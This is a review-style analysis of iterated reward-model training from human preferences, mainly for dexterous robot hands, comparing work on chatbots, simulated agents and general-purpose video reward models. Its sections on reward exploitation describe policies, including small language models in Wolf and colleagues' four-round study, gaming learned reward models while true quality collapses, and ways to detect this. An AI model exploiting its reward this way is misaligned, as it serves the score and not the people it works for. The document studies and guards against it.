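Research on chatbots provides the missing control, which is to keep the amount of data the same. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's comparisons were all of answers from early chatbots. The second model's were split equally among answers from early chatbots, answers that a reward model had selected as the best of several, and answers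 from chatbots already trained on a reward model. The researchers then used each reward model to train a new chatbot, with identical settings. People clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the second reward model.

Since the number of labels was the same, the newer comparisons must have been more useful than the old ones they replaced. This is stronger evidence for repeated rounds than the 2017 "no online queries" experiment, because the early chatbots could already hold a conversation, while the early clips in the 2017 experiment showed robots moving at random. But the chatbot result relied on tens of thousands of labels and involved text rather than grasping, so it may not carry over to robot manipulation.

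*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), is closer to robotics. They trained agents that move around a simulated room, pick up objects and follow spoken-style instructions from a person. Free-form sessions like these are hard to compare, so people watched one at a time and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. They made about 14 marks per five-minute session.

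The reward model estimates U, a measure of how good the situation is at each moment. If a person marked progress between an earlier and a later moment, the later one counts as preferred. If they marked a mistake, the earlier one does. Training fits these preferences using the Bradley–Terry model with U as the score. The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, so the rewards over a session add up to the final U minus the initial U.

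Abramson and colleagues ran two rounds on the instruction to build a tower. They began with an agent that had learned only by imitating people, collected 55,000 sessions with it, and trained a reward model and a new agent. They then collected 66,000 sessions with the new agent and trained both again on all the data. In both rounds, the reward model and the agent started from the weights of the imitation agent.

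People judged the agents on a fixed set of situations from held-out sessions. Each round produced a better agent, and the second-round agent scored higher than human players. The improvement can't be due to easier test cases, because the situations stayed the same, but it could be due to more data. The second reward model learned from more than twice as many sessions as the first. The test measured the agents' success, not how well each reward model predicted people's marks.

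### Scores that became more neutral

Ding and colleagues also plotted the reward model's scores for different policies on eight tasks in each of the first three rounds. The scores became more neutral over the rounds, showing weaker preferences for some policies over others. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a more delicate preference.

If fine-tuning has removed crossed fingers from all ten policies for a task, the remaining differences are small, and close scores may be right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores of two attempts should differ by 1.1 if people choose the better one 75% of the time, but by only 0.2 if they choose it 55% of the time.

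But the plots would look the same if the reward model were losing its ability to tell policies apart. Ding and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that a useful reward model must have a clear preference among the existing policies, and by that criterion neutral scores are a bad sign.

Conflicting labels from different rounds could cancel out when pooled. Suppose 70% of the older answers favor a quick handover over a gentle one, and 70% of an equal number of newer answers favor the gentle one. The pooled answers split evenly, so a reward model trained on them gives both kinds of handover the same score, even though people had a clear preference in each round.

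We can't tell from the plots which of these explanations is right, because both the model and the videos changed between rounds. A better check would be to score the same first-round videos with the first and third reward models. If the third model still separates attempts that people can easily tell apart, the policies have become more alike. If it gives those attempts similar scores, the model has become worse.

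People liked the policies more after later rounds of training, which supports the more optimistic reading. A reward model that could no longer recognize human-like motion would be unlikely to produce this improvement. Still, neutral scores give the reward model less influence on the policies.

### Why accuracy can fall while the model improves

As policies improve, a reward model can agree with human preferences less often, even if it hasn't become worse, because the pairs are harder to rank. In the first round, the robot may drop the ball in one attempt and catch it in the other, and almost any reward model will rank that pair correctly. By the fourth round, the robot catches the ball in both attempts, and the choice depends on how a thumb is bent.

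Bai and colleagues measured this effect with a single reward model trained on all their data. It predicted people's choices 74% of the time on answers from the early chatbots, 70% on the selected answers, and 67% on answers from chatbots trained with a reward model. Its training data included all three kinds of answers, so unfamiliar data is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. They conclude that the better answers were harder to tell apart.

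*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier generation of its chatbots, shows which comparisons are difficult. Labelers chose the better answer and graded how much better it was. The table gives the helpfulness reward model's accuracy for each grade.

| Labeler's grade | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

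Meta collected labels in 14 weekly batches. As the chatbot improved, the share of near-ties rose dramatically and the share of clear wins fell.

This shift alone is enough to lower average accuracy. If an early batch has equal numbers of pairs in all four grades, the average accuracy is 66%. If a later batch has 10% clear wins, 20% and 30% in the next two grades, and 40% near-ties, the same model scores 62%. A model 2 points better within every grade would score 64% on the later batch, which still looks like a decline. Comparing accuracy within each grade avoids this problem. In robotics, this would require a second question after each choice, such as whether the difference is large or small.

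Near-ties can also harm a reward model if software treats them as clear preferences. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot gave two equally correct answers to a question, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". The training method labeled the higher-scoring answer as better, so the reward model could learn only from superficial differences in wording.

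The "Not Sure" button used by Ding and colleagues prevents this but leaves fewer usable answers. If the undecided share rose from 50% to 70% as the policies converged, 1,000 comparisons would yield 300 preferences instead of 500, leaving fewer labels in the rounds where the differences are smallest.

### When people change their standards

People may also judge the same behavior differently once they have seen better. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with a virtual dog that participants were training to reach a goal without walking on certain squares. The dog's moves were fixed in advance. On the first two attempts, some participants saw it walk straight through the forbidden squares, some saw it take a safe detour, and some saw it take the best path. On the third attempt, all participants saw it take the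 detour.

People rated each of a dog's steps from −50 to 50, and their ratings of the same step depended on the dog's earlier attempts. The first step of the detour received an average rating of 9.8 after bad attempts, when it was progress, but −18.3 after earlier detours and −10.8 after perfect attempts.

Comparisons offer some protection against changing standards because the labeler judges both videos the same way. If a labeler becomes stricter about everything, both attempts seem worse but the preferred one stays the same. Comparisons don't protect against changes in what people care about, so a labeler who used to value speed and now values gentleness may reverse an old answer.

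In Torne and colleagues' shorts task, the labels shifted from folds to wrinkles. They attribute this to labelers writing their own criteria, but elsewhere the paper lists the task among those with a fixed set of criteria. If the set was fixed, the labelers may have kept the same standards and seen fewer differences in the folds.

Old labels don't always conflict with new ones. Preferring a completed fold to a missing one is compatible with preferring a smooth fold to a wrinkled one, so a reward model can learn both from pooled data. Contradictions arise when people change how they weigh one quality against another, as in the example of quick and gentle handovers. Scoring each quality separately reduces this risk, because a labeler's answer about speed doesn't depend on how much speed currently matters to them. Separate scores also make progress easier to track, because they mean the same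 thing in every round. On the table-setting task, errors in the formality of the arrangement fell to zero over the rounds.

### Test sets for every round

A fair test needs an old test set and a fresh one, both kept out of training. The old set contains pairs from the first round's policies and never changes. For the fresh set, researchers record new pairs in each round, after the policies have trained on the current reward model. People who supplied no training labels judge both sets, and each fresh pair gets two judges so that researchers can measure how often people agree with each other.

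Language-model researchers already do parts of this. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every weekly batch, as many as Ding and colleagues collected in a whole round. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports each reward model's accuracy separately on the starting policy's outputs and on outside data. The reward models differ in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, whose training pairs came from that policy.

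The most informative comparison has old and new reward models score the same pairs. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Pairs from | First-round reward model | Fourth-round reward model |
|---|---|---|
| First-round policies | 80% | 81% |
| Fourth-round policies | 62% | 72% |

Retraining improved the reward model. When both models are tested on the same pairs, the newer one is slightly better at judging old behavior and 10 points better at judging new behavior. If researchers instead tested each model only on policies from its own round, accuracy would seem to have fallen from 80% to 72%.

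Researchers should also test the reward model on each fresh set twice, before and after retraining. The first test shows how accurate the model remained while the policies were maximizing its score, and the second shows how much accuracy the new labels restored.

Different combinations of results point to different causes.

| Accuracy on the old set | Accuracy on the fresh set | Agreement between people on the fresh set | Likely explanation |
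|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | The reward model is keeping up with the policies |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | The policies have become harder to tell apart |
| Steady | Falls | Steady | The policies have moved to behavior that the model scores wrongly |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The model has forgotten old lessons, or people's standards have changed |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Something has gone wrong in retraining, such as a batch of careless labels |

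Meta saw forgetting when it trained the third version of its chatbot only on answers sampled from the second. The new version was worse at writing rhymes than earlier ones, and adding the best answers from all previous versions to the training data fixed the problem. To tell forgetting from changed standards, researchers can have people judge some of the old pairs again. If the new judgments match the old ones, the model has forgotten. If they differ, the old test set is out of date and its labels need replacing.

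The original labelers should judge some of the same pairs as the new labelers. If the reward model predicts the original group's judgments much better than the new group's, it has learned tastes that other people don't share.

A test with 200 decided pairs has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points when accuracy is 75%. If half the answers are "Not Sure", researchers need 400 comparisons to get 200 decided ones. If two people judge each pair and each judgment takes 15 seconds, the test takes over three hours per round, nearly as long as collecting the 1,000 training labels. A team without that much time could run the full test only after the first and last rounds, but would then learn too late about a problem that began in the second.

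### Reward exploitation over four rounds

The most serious pattern is reward exploitation, in which policies earn high scores for behavior that people don't want. New labels should correct each error in the reward model, but the retrained model may have other errors that policies can exploit.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) follows this process through four rounds with small language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labelers, and reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from its labels for 1,000 prompts per round. Because the large model could score everything, the researchers could track both the learned score and the "true" score throughout training, which is impossible with human labelers. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

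Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. In the first round, the true score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point, while the learned reward model's score stayed high. By the fourth round, the gap between the two scores was much smaller. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the policy still exploited the reward model to some extent in every version.

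| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | All rounds pooled, the newest round only, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling was best |
| Reward for the policy | The newest reward model, or various combinations of all of them | Little difference, though combinations did better with the larger reward models |
| Starting point for the policy | The original policy, the previous round's policy, or a blend | The original policy was most robust |

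Pooling gave the fourth reward model four times as many labels as either of the other two options. The fixed-size sample, which also covered all four rounds, was only slightly better than the newest labels alone. Pooling therefore seems to help mostly because it provides more labels, and less because it keeps a record of old behavior.

The choice of starting point had a larger effect. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the reward again in the second round, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues point to the loss of randomness during long training, since a policy that always gives nearly the same answer can't discover a better one. Blending the old and new policies steadily improved the average score but did not fix the worst cases. Restarting from the original policy avoided the problem but discarded what the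 policy had learned.

Other results also show that repetition alone is not enough. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that with earlier methods, which update a chatbot continually from new feedback, performance improves for a number of batches and then collapses. Its method prevents this with a training adjustment called an affirmative nudge.

Detecting that a policy is exploiting its reward model doesn't require new labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a chatbot on the first model's score and used the second model only to check the chatbot. The two scores initially agreed, but the first model's score later rose above the second's, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting errors specific to the first model. This check can't detect errors that both models share.

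### How far this applies to robots

Ding and colleagues pooled their labels, as Wolf and colleagues recommend. But in each round they continued training the policy from the previous round, which was the least robust option for the language models. People liked their policies more after four rounds than after one, so there is no sign of a similar collapse.

The task reward and the limit on the learned score probably helped, since both reduce what a policy can gain from the reward model's errors. Wolf and colleagues used no task reward and only a very small penalty for moving away from the original policy. Their failures with continued policies also came from versions that used the fixed-size sample of labels, so they did not test the combination that Ding and colleagues chose.

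Other differences make robots look harder. Human labelers get tired, change their standards and miss details such as a bent finger because of the camera angle. The 7-billion-parameter model that labeled the simulated data had none of these faults, so later rounds might correct fewer errors with real labels than they did in the simulation. The distance at which the language models collapsed can't be converted into a safe limit for robots either, because a tiny shift in a throwing motion can matter more than a large change in wording.

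The case for pooling labels is therefore fairly strong, since it requires almost nothing extra and the reason for it doesn't depend on language. Whether to restart the policies is less clear. In simulation, restarting takes only computing time. On a real arm that learns by trial and error, it means repeating hours of practice. The method of Torne and colleagues avoids this because the policy learns from stored attempts, so it can restart without the robot moving.

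For robots that do have to practice, an easier safeguard is to keep the policies from every round and have people compare the newest ones with the previous ones. If the learned score has risen but people prefer the older policies, researchers can start the next round from those instead. Comparing only with the original policies, as Ding and colleagues did, could miss the problem, because a policy can get worse for a round or two and still be better than the original.

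## How agreement varies from task to task

Ding and colleagues used one reward model for all 17 tasks, so the growing preference for their fine-tuned policies is an average over very different tasks, from catching a ball to opening a door. That average could reflect a modest improvement on every task or a large improvement on a few.

### One reward model for every task

A task-agnostic reward model gives a motion the same score whatever the robot is trying to do. Ding and colleagues' model is task-agnostic because its inputs describe only the fingers. They assume that natural hand motion looks alike in every task, and suggest that it roughly follows a few general principles, such as using little energy, keeping friction low and staying within the limits of the joints.

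Training one model on all tasks lets it learn from all the answers. If half the answers were "Not Sure", four rounds produced about 2,000 usable preferences. A separate model for each task would have had only about 120.

A shared model can score postures wrongly because the same posture can be natural in one task and odd in another. People curl their fingers to twist off a bottle cap but may straighten them to push a block. Suppose people prefer curled fingers 80% of the time in two tasks, and straight fingers 80% of the time in a third. With equal numbers of comparisons from each task, the pooled answers favor curled fingers 60% of the time. The best-fitting shared model then scores curled fingers higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in every task. Separate models would have a gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, favoring curled fingers in the first two tasks and straight fingers in the third. The shared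 model's preference is therefore too weak in the first two tasks and wrong in the third.

A real network may do better than this because finger motion contains clues about the task. A hand that suddenly opens is probably throwing something, so the network can learn to score a posture differently when it comes just before such a movement.

### Results on the 17 training tasks

The table shows each task's margin, which is the percentage of trials in which people preferred the fine-tuned policy minus the percentage in which they preferred the original.

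| Task | Margin after first round (points) | Margin after fourth round (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | +14 | +74 |
| HandOver | −7 | +52 |
| PushBlock | +8 | +41 |
| DoorOpenOutward | +24 | +33 |
| BottleCap | 0 | +29 |
| DoorCloseInward | −18 | +27 |
| CatchAbreast | −26 | +26 |
| ShadowHand | −3 | +24 |
| LiftUnderarm | +14 | +24 |
| Switch | −3 | +18 |
| Scissors | +17 | +14 |
| DoorOpenInward | −3 | +12 |
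| BlockStack | 0 | +7 |
| CatchUnderarm | +21 | +7 |
| TwoCatchUnderarm | −5 | +4 |
| CatchOver2Underarm | +20 | 0 |
| GraspAndPlace | −8 | −3 |

The margin rose on 14 tasks and fell on three. On Pen, people preferred the fine-tuned policy in 74% of the final trials and never preferred the original. On GraspAndPlace, they slightly preferred the original.

Each row is based on very few trials, since the 500 in each round average about 29 per task. The published fractions for Pen, for example, fit 20 wins, no losses and 7 undecided trials. A typical margin therefore has a standard error of about 12 points and a 95% interval of about 24 points either side. The GraspAndPlace result is compatible with a real advantage of 20 points for the fine-tuned policy.

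Taken individually, only Pen and HandOver are clear successes by a sign test on the final margins. If people had no real preference, a result as lopsided as Pen's would occur about once in 500,000 tries, and one like HandOver's (17 wins to 1) about once in 7,000. PushBlock's 13 to 2 is less convincing. It would occur about once in 135 tries, and with 17 tasks there is about a one in eight chance that at least one would be that lopsided by luck.

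Changes between rounds are even less certain because both margins contain error. The standard error of a change is about 17 points, so chance could explain all three falls, the largest of which was 20 points. These three tasks also had some of the highest margins in the first round. Some of those early leads were probably due to luck, which is unlikely to recur in a second set of trials.

The final margins for the 17 tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, whereas chance alone would produce about 12 if the reward model helped equally on every task. Without Pen and HandOver, the standard deviation falls to 13, about what chance would produce, and the average margin for the other 15 tasks is 18 points.

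The results are therefore consistent with a moderate improvement on most tasks and a very large one on two. This gives the premise reasonable support, although 29 trials per task are too few to rule out that the reward model failed completely on a few of them. There is no obvious pattern by type of task. HandOver involves catching, but so do three of the five tasks at the bottom of the table.

### Four unseen tasks

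Ding and colleagues tested the final reward model on four new tasks that had supplied none of its labels, using the same simulated hands. They trained ten original policies per task for 50,000 episodes, then fine-tuned them with the reward model for another 20,000.

People preferred the fine-tuned policies in 24.9% of trials and the originals in 13.0%, and were not sure in the remaining 62.1%. The overall margin of 12 points was about half the 22-point margin on the training tasks. Such a lead would rarely arise by chance over 500 independent trials.

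However, judging by their names and descriptions, each new task closely resembles one of the training tasks. Ding and colleagues changed the object or the goal of the movement.

| Unseen task | Preferred fine-tuned | Preferred original | Margin (points) | Closest training task | Its final margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatchAbreastPen | 32.7% | 8.6% | +24 | CatchAbreast | +26 |
| TwoCatchAbreast | 25.0% | 14.8% | +10 | TwoCatchUnderarm | +4 |
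| CatchUnderarmPen | 21.9% | 13.4% | +9 | CatchUnderarm | +7 |
| GraspAndPlaceEgg | 20.9% | 14.7% | +6 | GraspAndPlace | −3 |

The margins on the unseen tasks were about as large as those on the related training tasks, which averaged only 8 points. Three of the four unseen tasks are variations on tasks where the reward model had achieved little, so the smaller overall margin may come from the choice of tasks and not from difficulty in transferring the model. The margins on the related tasks are imprecise, so a real loss in transfer is still possible.

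With about 125 trials per task, only CatchAbreastPen gives a clear result on its own. The other three tasks lean in the same direction, and a combined lead as large as theirs would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

These results are good evidence that the reward model works with a new object. This is expected because the model has no information about objects, and a pen affects its score only by changing how the fingers move. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about new kinds of movement, such as typing or using a knife.

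Longer training may also account for part of the improvement, because Ding and colleagues do not describe training the original policies for the same extra 20,000 episodes without the reward model. On TwoCatchAbreast, no policy completed the task, with or without fine-tuning, so people were comparing how the hands threw the balls.

### The three dropped tasks

The averages exclude SwingCup, Kettle and DoorCloseOutward, which Ding and colleagues dropped after watching the first videos. On Kettle and DoorCloseOutward, the training algorithm failed to learn the task even with a bonus for exploration. A reward for human-like finger movement was unlikely to help, because it contains no information about how to close a door. On SwingCup, no policy moved in a human-like way.

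Dropping these three tasks raises the average, but it can't explain the whole result. If people had seen no difference on them, the average margin over all 20 tasks would be 19 points instead of 22. If people had preferred the original policy in every trial of the three tasks, the margin would still be about 4 points. Average success would fall from 0.47 to about 0.40 if the fine-tuned policies never completed the missing tasks.

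The omission matters more for the word "universal" in the paper's title. The reward model improves motions that a policy can already make, and the dropped tasks are examples of where this isn't enough. But the researchers kept at least one task that the policies failed to complete. On Switch, the success rate was zero both before and after fine-tuning, yet people preferred the fine-tuned motion by 18 points. The researchers seem to have chosen which tasks to drop by watching the videos rather than by applying a fixed success threshold.

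### Trials on a physical hand

Ding and colleagues also used the final reward model to fine-tune policies in simulation for a physical robot. They had only one Shadow Hand, mounted on an arm, but the reward model needed no changes because it scores each hand separately. In one task the hand pulled the cap off a pen fixed to a table, and in the other, called Relocate, it pushed a cube toward a target.

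The paper shows two trials of each task with fine-tuning and two without. It describes the fine-tuned motions as smoother and, especially on Pen, more human-like, and reports that the fine-tuned policies completed the tasks better. Pen also had the best result in simulation. The paper gives no success rates, and nobody compared the videos blind to which policy produced them. The eight recordings show that the fine-tuned policies can run on a real hand, but they are too few to establish how often those policies do better. The paper also states that fine-tuning will not improve task completion in general.

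### Adapting the reward model to a new task

Another approach is to give each task its own reward model but try to learn it from very few answers. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, first train a reward model on old tasks and then adapt it to each new one.

Simply fitting one model to all the old tasks would not work well. If one task is to open a door and another is to close it, a model with no information about the task can't satisfy both. Hejna and Sadigh use a method called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for a good starting point instead of a good compromise. If w stands for the reward model's weights and Lᵢ for its comparison loss on old task i, pretraining looks for the w that minimizes

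Σᵢ Lᵢ(w − α × gradient of Lᵢ at w).

The expression in parentheses gives the weights after one training step of size α on task i. Pretraining therefore measures the loss only after the model has adapted. The resulting model may be poor at every old task at first, but it needs only a few steps to become good at any of them. If new tasks share enough structure with the old ones, the model should adapt to them just as quickly.

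The old tasks came from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Hejna and Sadigh used 10 tasks with 25 arrangements of each and generated 6,000 comparisons per arrangement, or 1.5 million in all. A program labeled each comparison using the true reward. The method reduces the number of labels needed for a new task only if many labels from old tasks already exist.

When the arm starts a new task, the system collects answers in short sessions. After each session, it resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and adapts it again using all the answers so far. Ding and colleagues instead continue from the previous round's model. In this system, a version that kept training from one session to the next generally did worse than the one that reset.

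With a synthetic labeler, 200 comparisons were enough for the adapted models on closing a window or a door, 500 on unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 on opening a drawer and 2,500 on sweeping an object into a hole. The adapted models matched training on the true reward on every task except pressing the button. PEBBLE, which learns each task from scratch, could not learn useful policies from the same number of comparisons and needed about 20 times as many to reach similar results.

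Savings of this size make human labeling realistic. One person, an expert in this kind of learning, used 64 comparisons to train a policy to close a window and 100 to train one to close a door. This took about 45 minutes for the window and an hour for the door, including computer training time. Pretraining also made the comparisons easier to judge, because the arm soon began to interact with the window and the videos differed visibly. PEBBLE often showed two nearly identical arm positions.

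But experience from old tasks can also mislead the reward model. PEBBLE could not learn to close the window from human answers, yet it made real progress on the door by slamming the arm into it. The pretrained model favored reaching for the handle first, which Hejna and Sadigh think held it back. They expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the old ones.

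Mistaken answers matter more when each person gives only a few answers. In one test, four people each gave 48 answers to teach a simple arm to reach a target, and performance declined once fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

Hejna and Sadigh also moved policies from simulation to a physical Franka arm, apparently using synthetic answers throughout. When the arm had to reach a point, it stopped an average of 6 centimeters away, compared with 11 to 13 for PEBBLE. When it had to push a block, it left the block an average of 19 centimeters from one target and 6 from the other, compared with 28 and 17 for PEBBLE. These are clear improvements, but none of the averages met the paper's standard for success, which was coming within 2.5 centimeters for reaching and 5 for pushing.

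For human-like motion, a shared reward model could supply the starting point, and 50 or 100 answers about a new task could correct it where people's preferences depend on the object. Ding and colleagues cite few-shot learning but did not try this combination. Judging from their results, it might be most useful on tasks such as GraspAndPlace, where the shared model brought no visible benefit.

### General-purpose reward models

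By 2026, researchers were building reward models meant to work on almost any robot and task. These models take a video and a written instruction, so their input describes the robot's task, unlike the input to Ding and colleagues' model.

*RoboReward* trains a VLM to give each attempt a score from 1 to 5. Liang and colleagues train theirs, called Robometer, to estimate progress at each moment and to compare attempts. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, do no reward training at all. They give an existing VLM the video so far, with a statement that it shows the robot completing the task, and use

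reward = log(probability that the next word is "True").

For 150 successful attempts, the VLM's log-probability averaged −1.68 (about 19%) with the right instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. The VLM assigned a low probability even to successes, but only the difference matters for training.

| Source | Training data for the reward model | Who supplied the labels | Agreement on unseen tasks or robots | Effect on policies |
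|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboReward* | 45,072 scored episodes | People scored about 7,300 attempts; software made or assigned the rest | Average error of 0.67 on a scale from 1 to 5 | Success rose from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80% on two tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Nobody | Correlation of 0.94 with the order of frames | Partial success rose from 48% with plain imitation to 68% over six tasks |
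| Liang and colleagues | Over a million trajectories | Mostly software, plus existing human scores | Kendall's tau of 0.64 | Success rose from 20% to 85% and from 20% to 70% on two tasks |

### Where the labels come from

Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so both training projects had to create examples of failure. *RoboReward* pairs successful videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a failure at cleaning the pot. It also cuts videos short so that the robot appears to stop before finishing. Liang and colleagues also pair videos with the wrong instructions, and they play parts of videos backward so that the robot seems to undo its work.

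In *RoboReward*, real failures on one type of robot taught a smaller model little about failures on others, and manufactured failures supplied the missing variety. When the model was trained only on the human-scored attempts and unaltered successes, its average error across the whole test set was 1.45 points. Adding the manufactured failures reduced it to 0.85. On the human-scored part of the test, which came from the same type of robot as the human-scored training data, the error was about 0.80 with or without them.

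People are more involved in the tests than in the training, but their judgments are not always independent of the models. A person checked each of the 2,831 test examples for *RoboReward*, but the screen showed GPT-5 mini's explanation of why the proposed score was right. The same VLM had helped write and filter the altered examples. It ranked second of the 22 models tested, ahead of the larger GPT-5, perhaps partly because the labels reflect its standards. Training improved the 8-billion-parameter model less on attempts that human evaluators had scored, where its error fell from 0.85 to 0.77, than on the rest of the test, where it fell from 0.89 to 0.66.

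### Agreement on new tasks and robots

*RoboReward* tests its model on instructions that never appeared in training, though mostly with familiar types of robot. The model's average error is 0.67 on a scale of 1 to 5. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common, so the model's scores are useful but far from exact. The error depends heavily on the setting, and it was 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel.

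Liang and colleagues use a harder test, with 976 new recordings from three institutions. The recordings cover six types of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from the training data. Liang and colleagues' model scored a tau of 0.64, which means it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The 4-billion-parameter version of *RoboReward*'s model scored 0.50. When Liang and colleagues trained their design on *RoboReward*'s data, it scored 0.55, so most of the advantage came from more varied data.

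Their model's performance also varied from task to task. In a separate test of failure detection, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.94 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel. For towel folding, it did no better than a simple method that measured the policy's uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues tested their method, TOPReward, on successful attempts at 113 tasks with four kinds of robot setup. Its correlation with the order of the frames was 0.94, compared with 0.86 for Robometer. Liang and colleagues found the opposite ranking on their own recordings, with 0.94 for Robometer and 0.40 for TOPReward. The two papers use different versions of the correlation, but this can't explain the reversal, because TOPReward also leads in Chen and colleagues' test under the version that Liang and colleagues use. The format of the question may be part of the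 reason. When Chen and colleagues put the question in the usual chat format, the average correlation for one VLM fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

Each paper reports that its own method did best on its own recordings. A team with a new robot would learn more from labeling a few hundred of its own attempts than from either set of published figures. General VLMs are also improving quickly, and the GPT-6 Astra results in *FLORA* are well ahead of those from the VLMs in these early 2026 tests.

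### Whether they can replace human judgment

The most direct evidence comes from *RoboReward*, which trained the same policy with three sources of reward. One source was a person who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The table shows how often the policy succeeded in 20 trials on a real arm.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
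| Person | 75% | 90% |
| *RoboReward* model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google VLM | 10% | 45% |

The person's rewards produced the best policies, but their lead over the *RoboReward* model's was five trials in one comparison and two in the other, which could be chance. The model came close to replacing the person for judging whether a simple task succeeded.

The *RoboReward* model did less well in experiments by Liang and colleagues. It often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and trained the policy to repeat the mistake. On a two-stage task, it did not improve on the starting policy's 20% success rate, while Robometer raised success to 70%. People still had to put the objects back between attempts.

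Chen and colleagues tested a safer use of their scores, giving more weight to the useful parts of 50 human demonstrations per task. The policy therefore never searched for behavior that the VLM overrates. Partial success improved on all six tasks, by 0.7 to 3 points out of 10.

General-purpose reward models also give a better start for learning from new labels. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on about 11,000 successful and failed attempts from another dataset, and its tau rose from 0.44 to 0.80. The VLM they had built Robometer on reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning. Adjusting a small set of added weights on a single graphics processor gave Robometer a tau of 0.79. These labels described success and failure, so it isn't known whether Robometer would learn equally well from labels of what people find graceful.

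All three models mainly measure progress, which is a reason for doubt. *RoboReward*'s scoring guide bases the score on the final state, so a hand that places a cup with twisted fingers gets a 5 if the cup ends up in the right place. Robometer's progress target is the same for a jerky expert video as for a smooth one.

Robometer's input also leaves out much of the evidence about style, because it consists of eight frames spread over the whole attempt so far. Liang and colleagues fixed this number so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality, but this also hides how fast the robot moved. Ding and colleagues' model receives eight time steps that are close enough together to reveal a jerk.

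An instruction could specify style, such as asking the robot to pass the object gently. TOPReward would be the easiest to test this way because it needs no retraining. But Chen and colleagues evaluated it on task completion and warn that it may be unreliable when success depends on small details that the VLM can't distinguish.

For now, the two kinds of reward model suit different parts of the job. A general-purpose model could replace the task reward that programmers otherwise write by hand for every task, while people compare how the robot moves. Torne and colleagues, whose paper came out after all three, criticize progress-based rewards for ignoring how a robot does a task, and still collect new human preferences for each task.

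People would also have to keep watching the new videos, because a policy can exploit the errors of a general-purpose model too.
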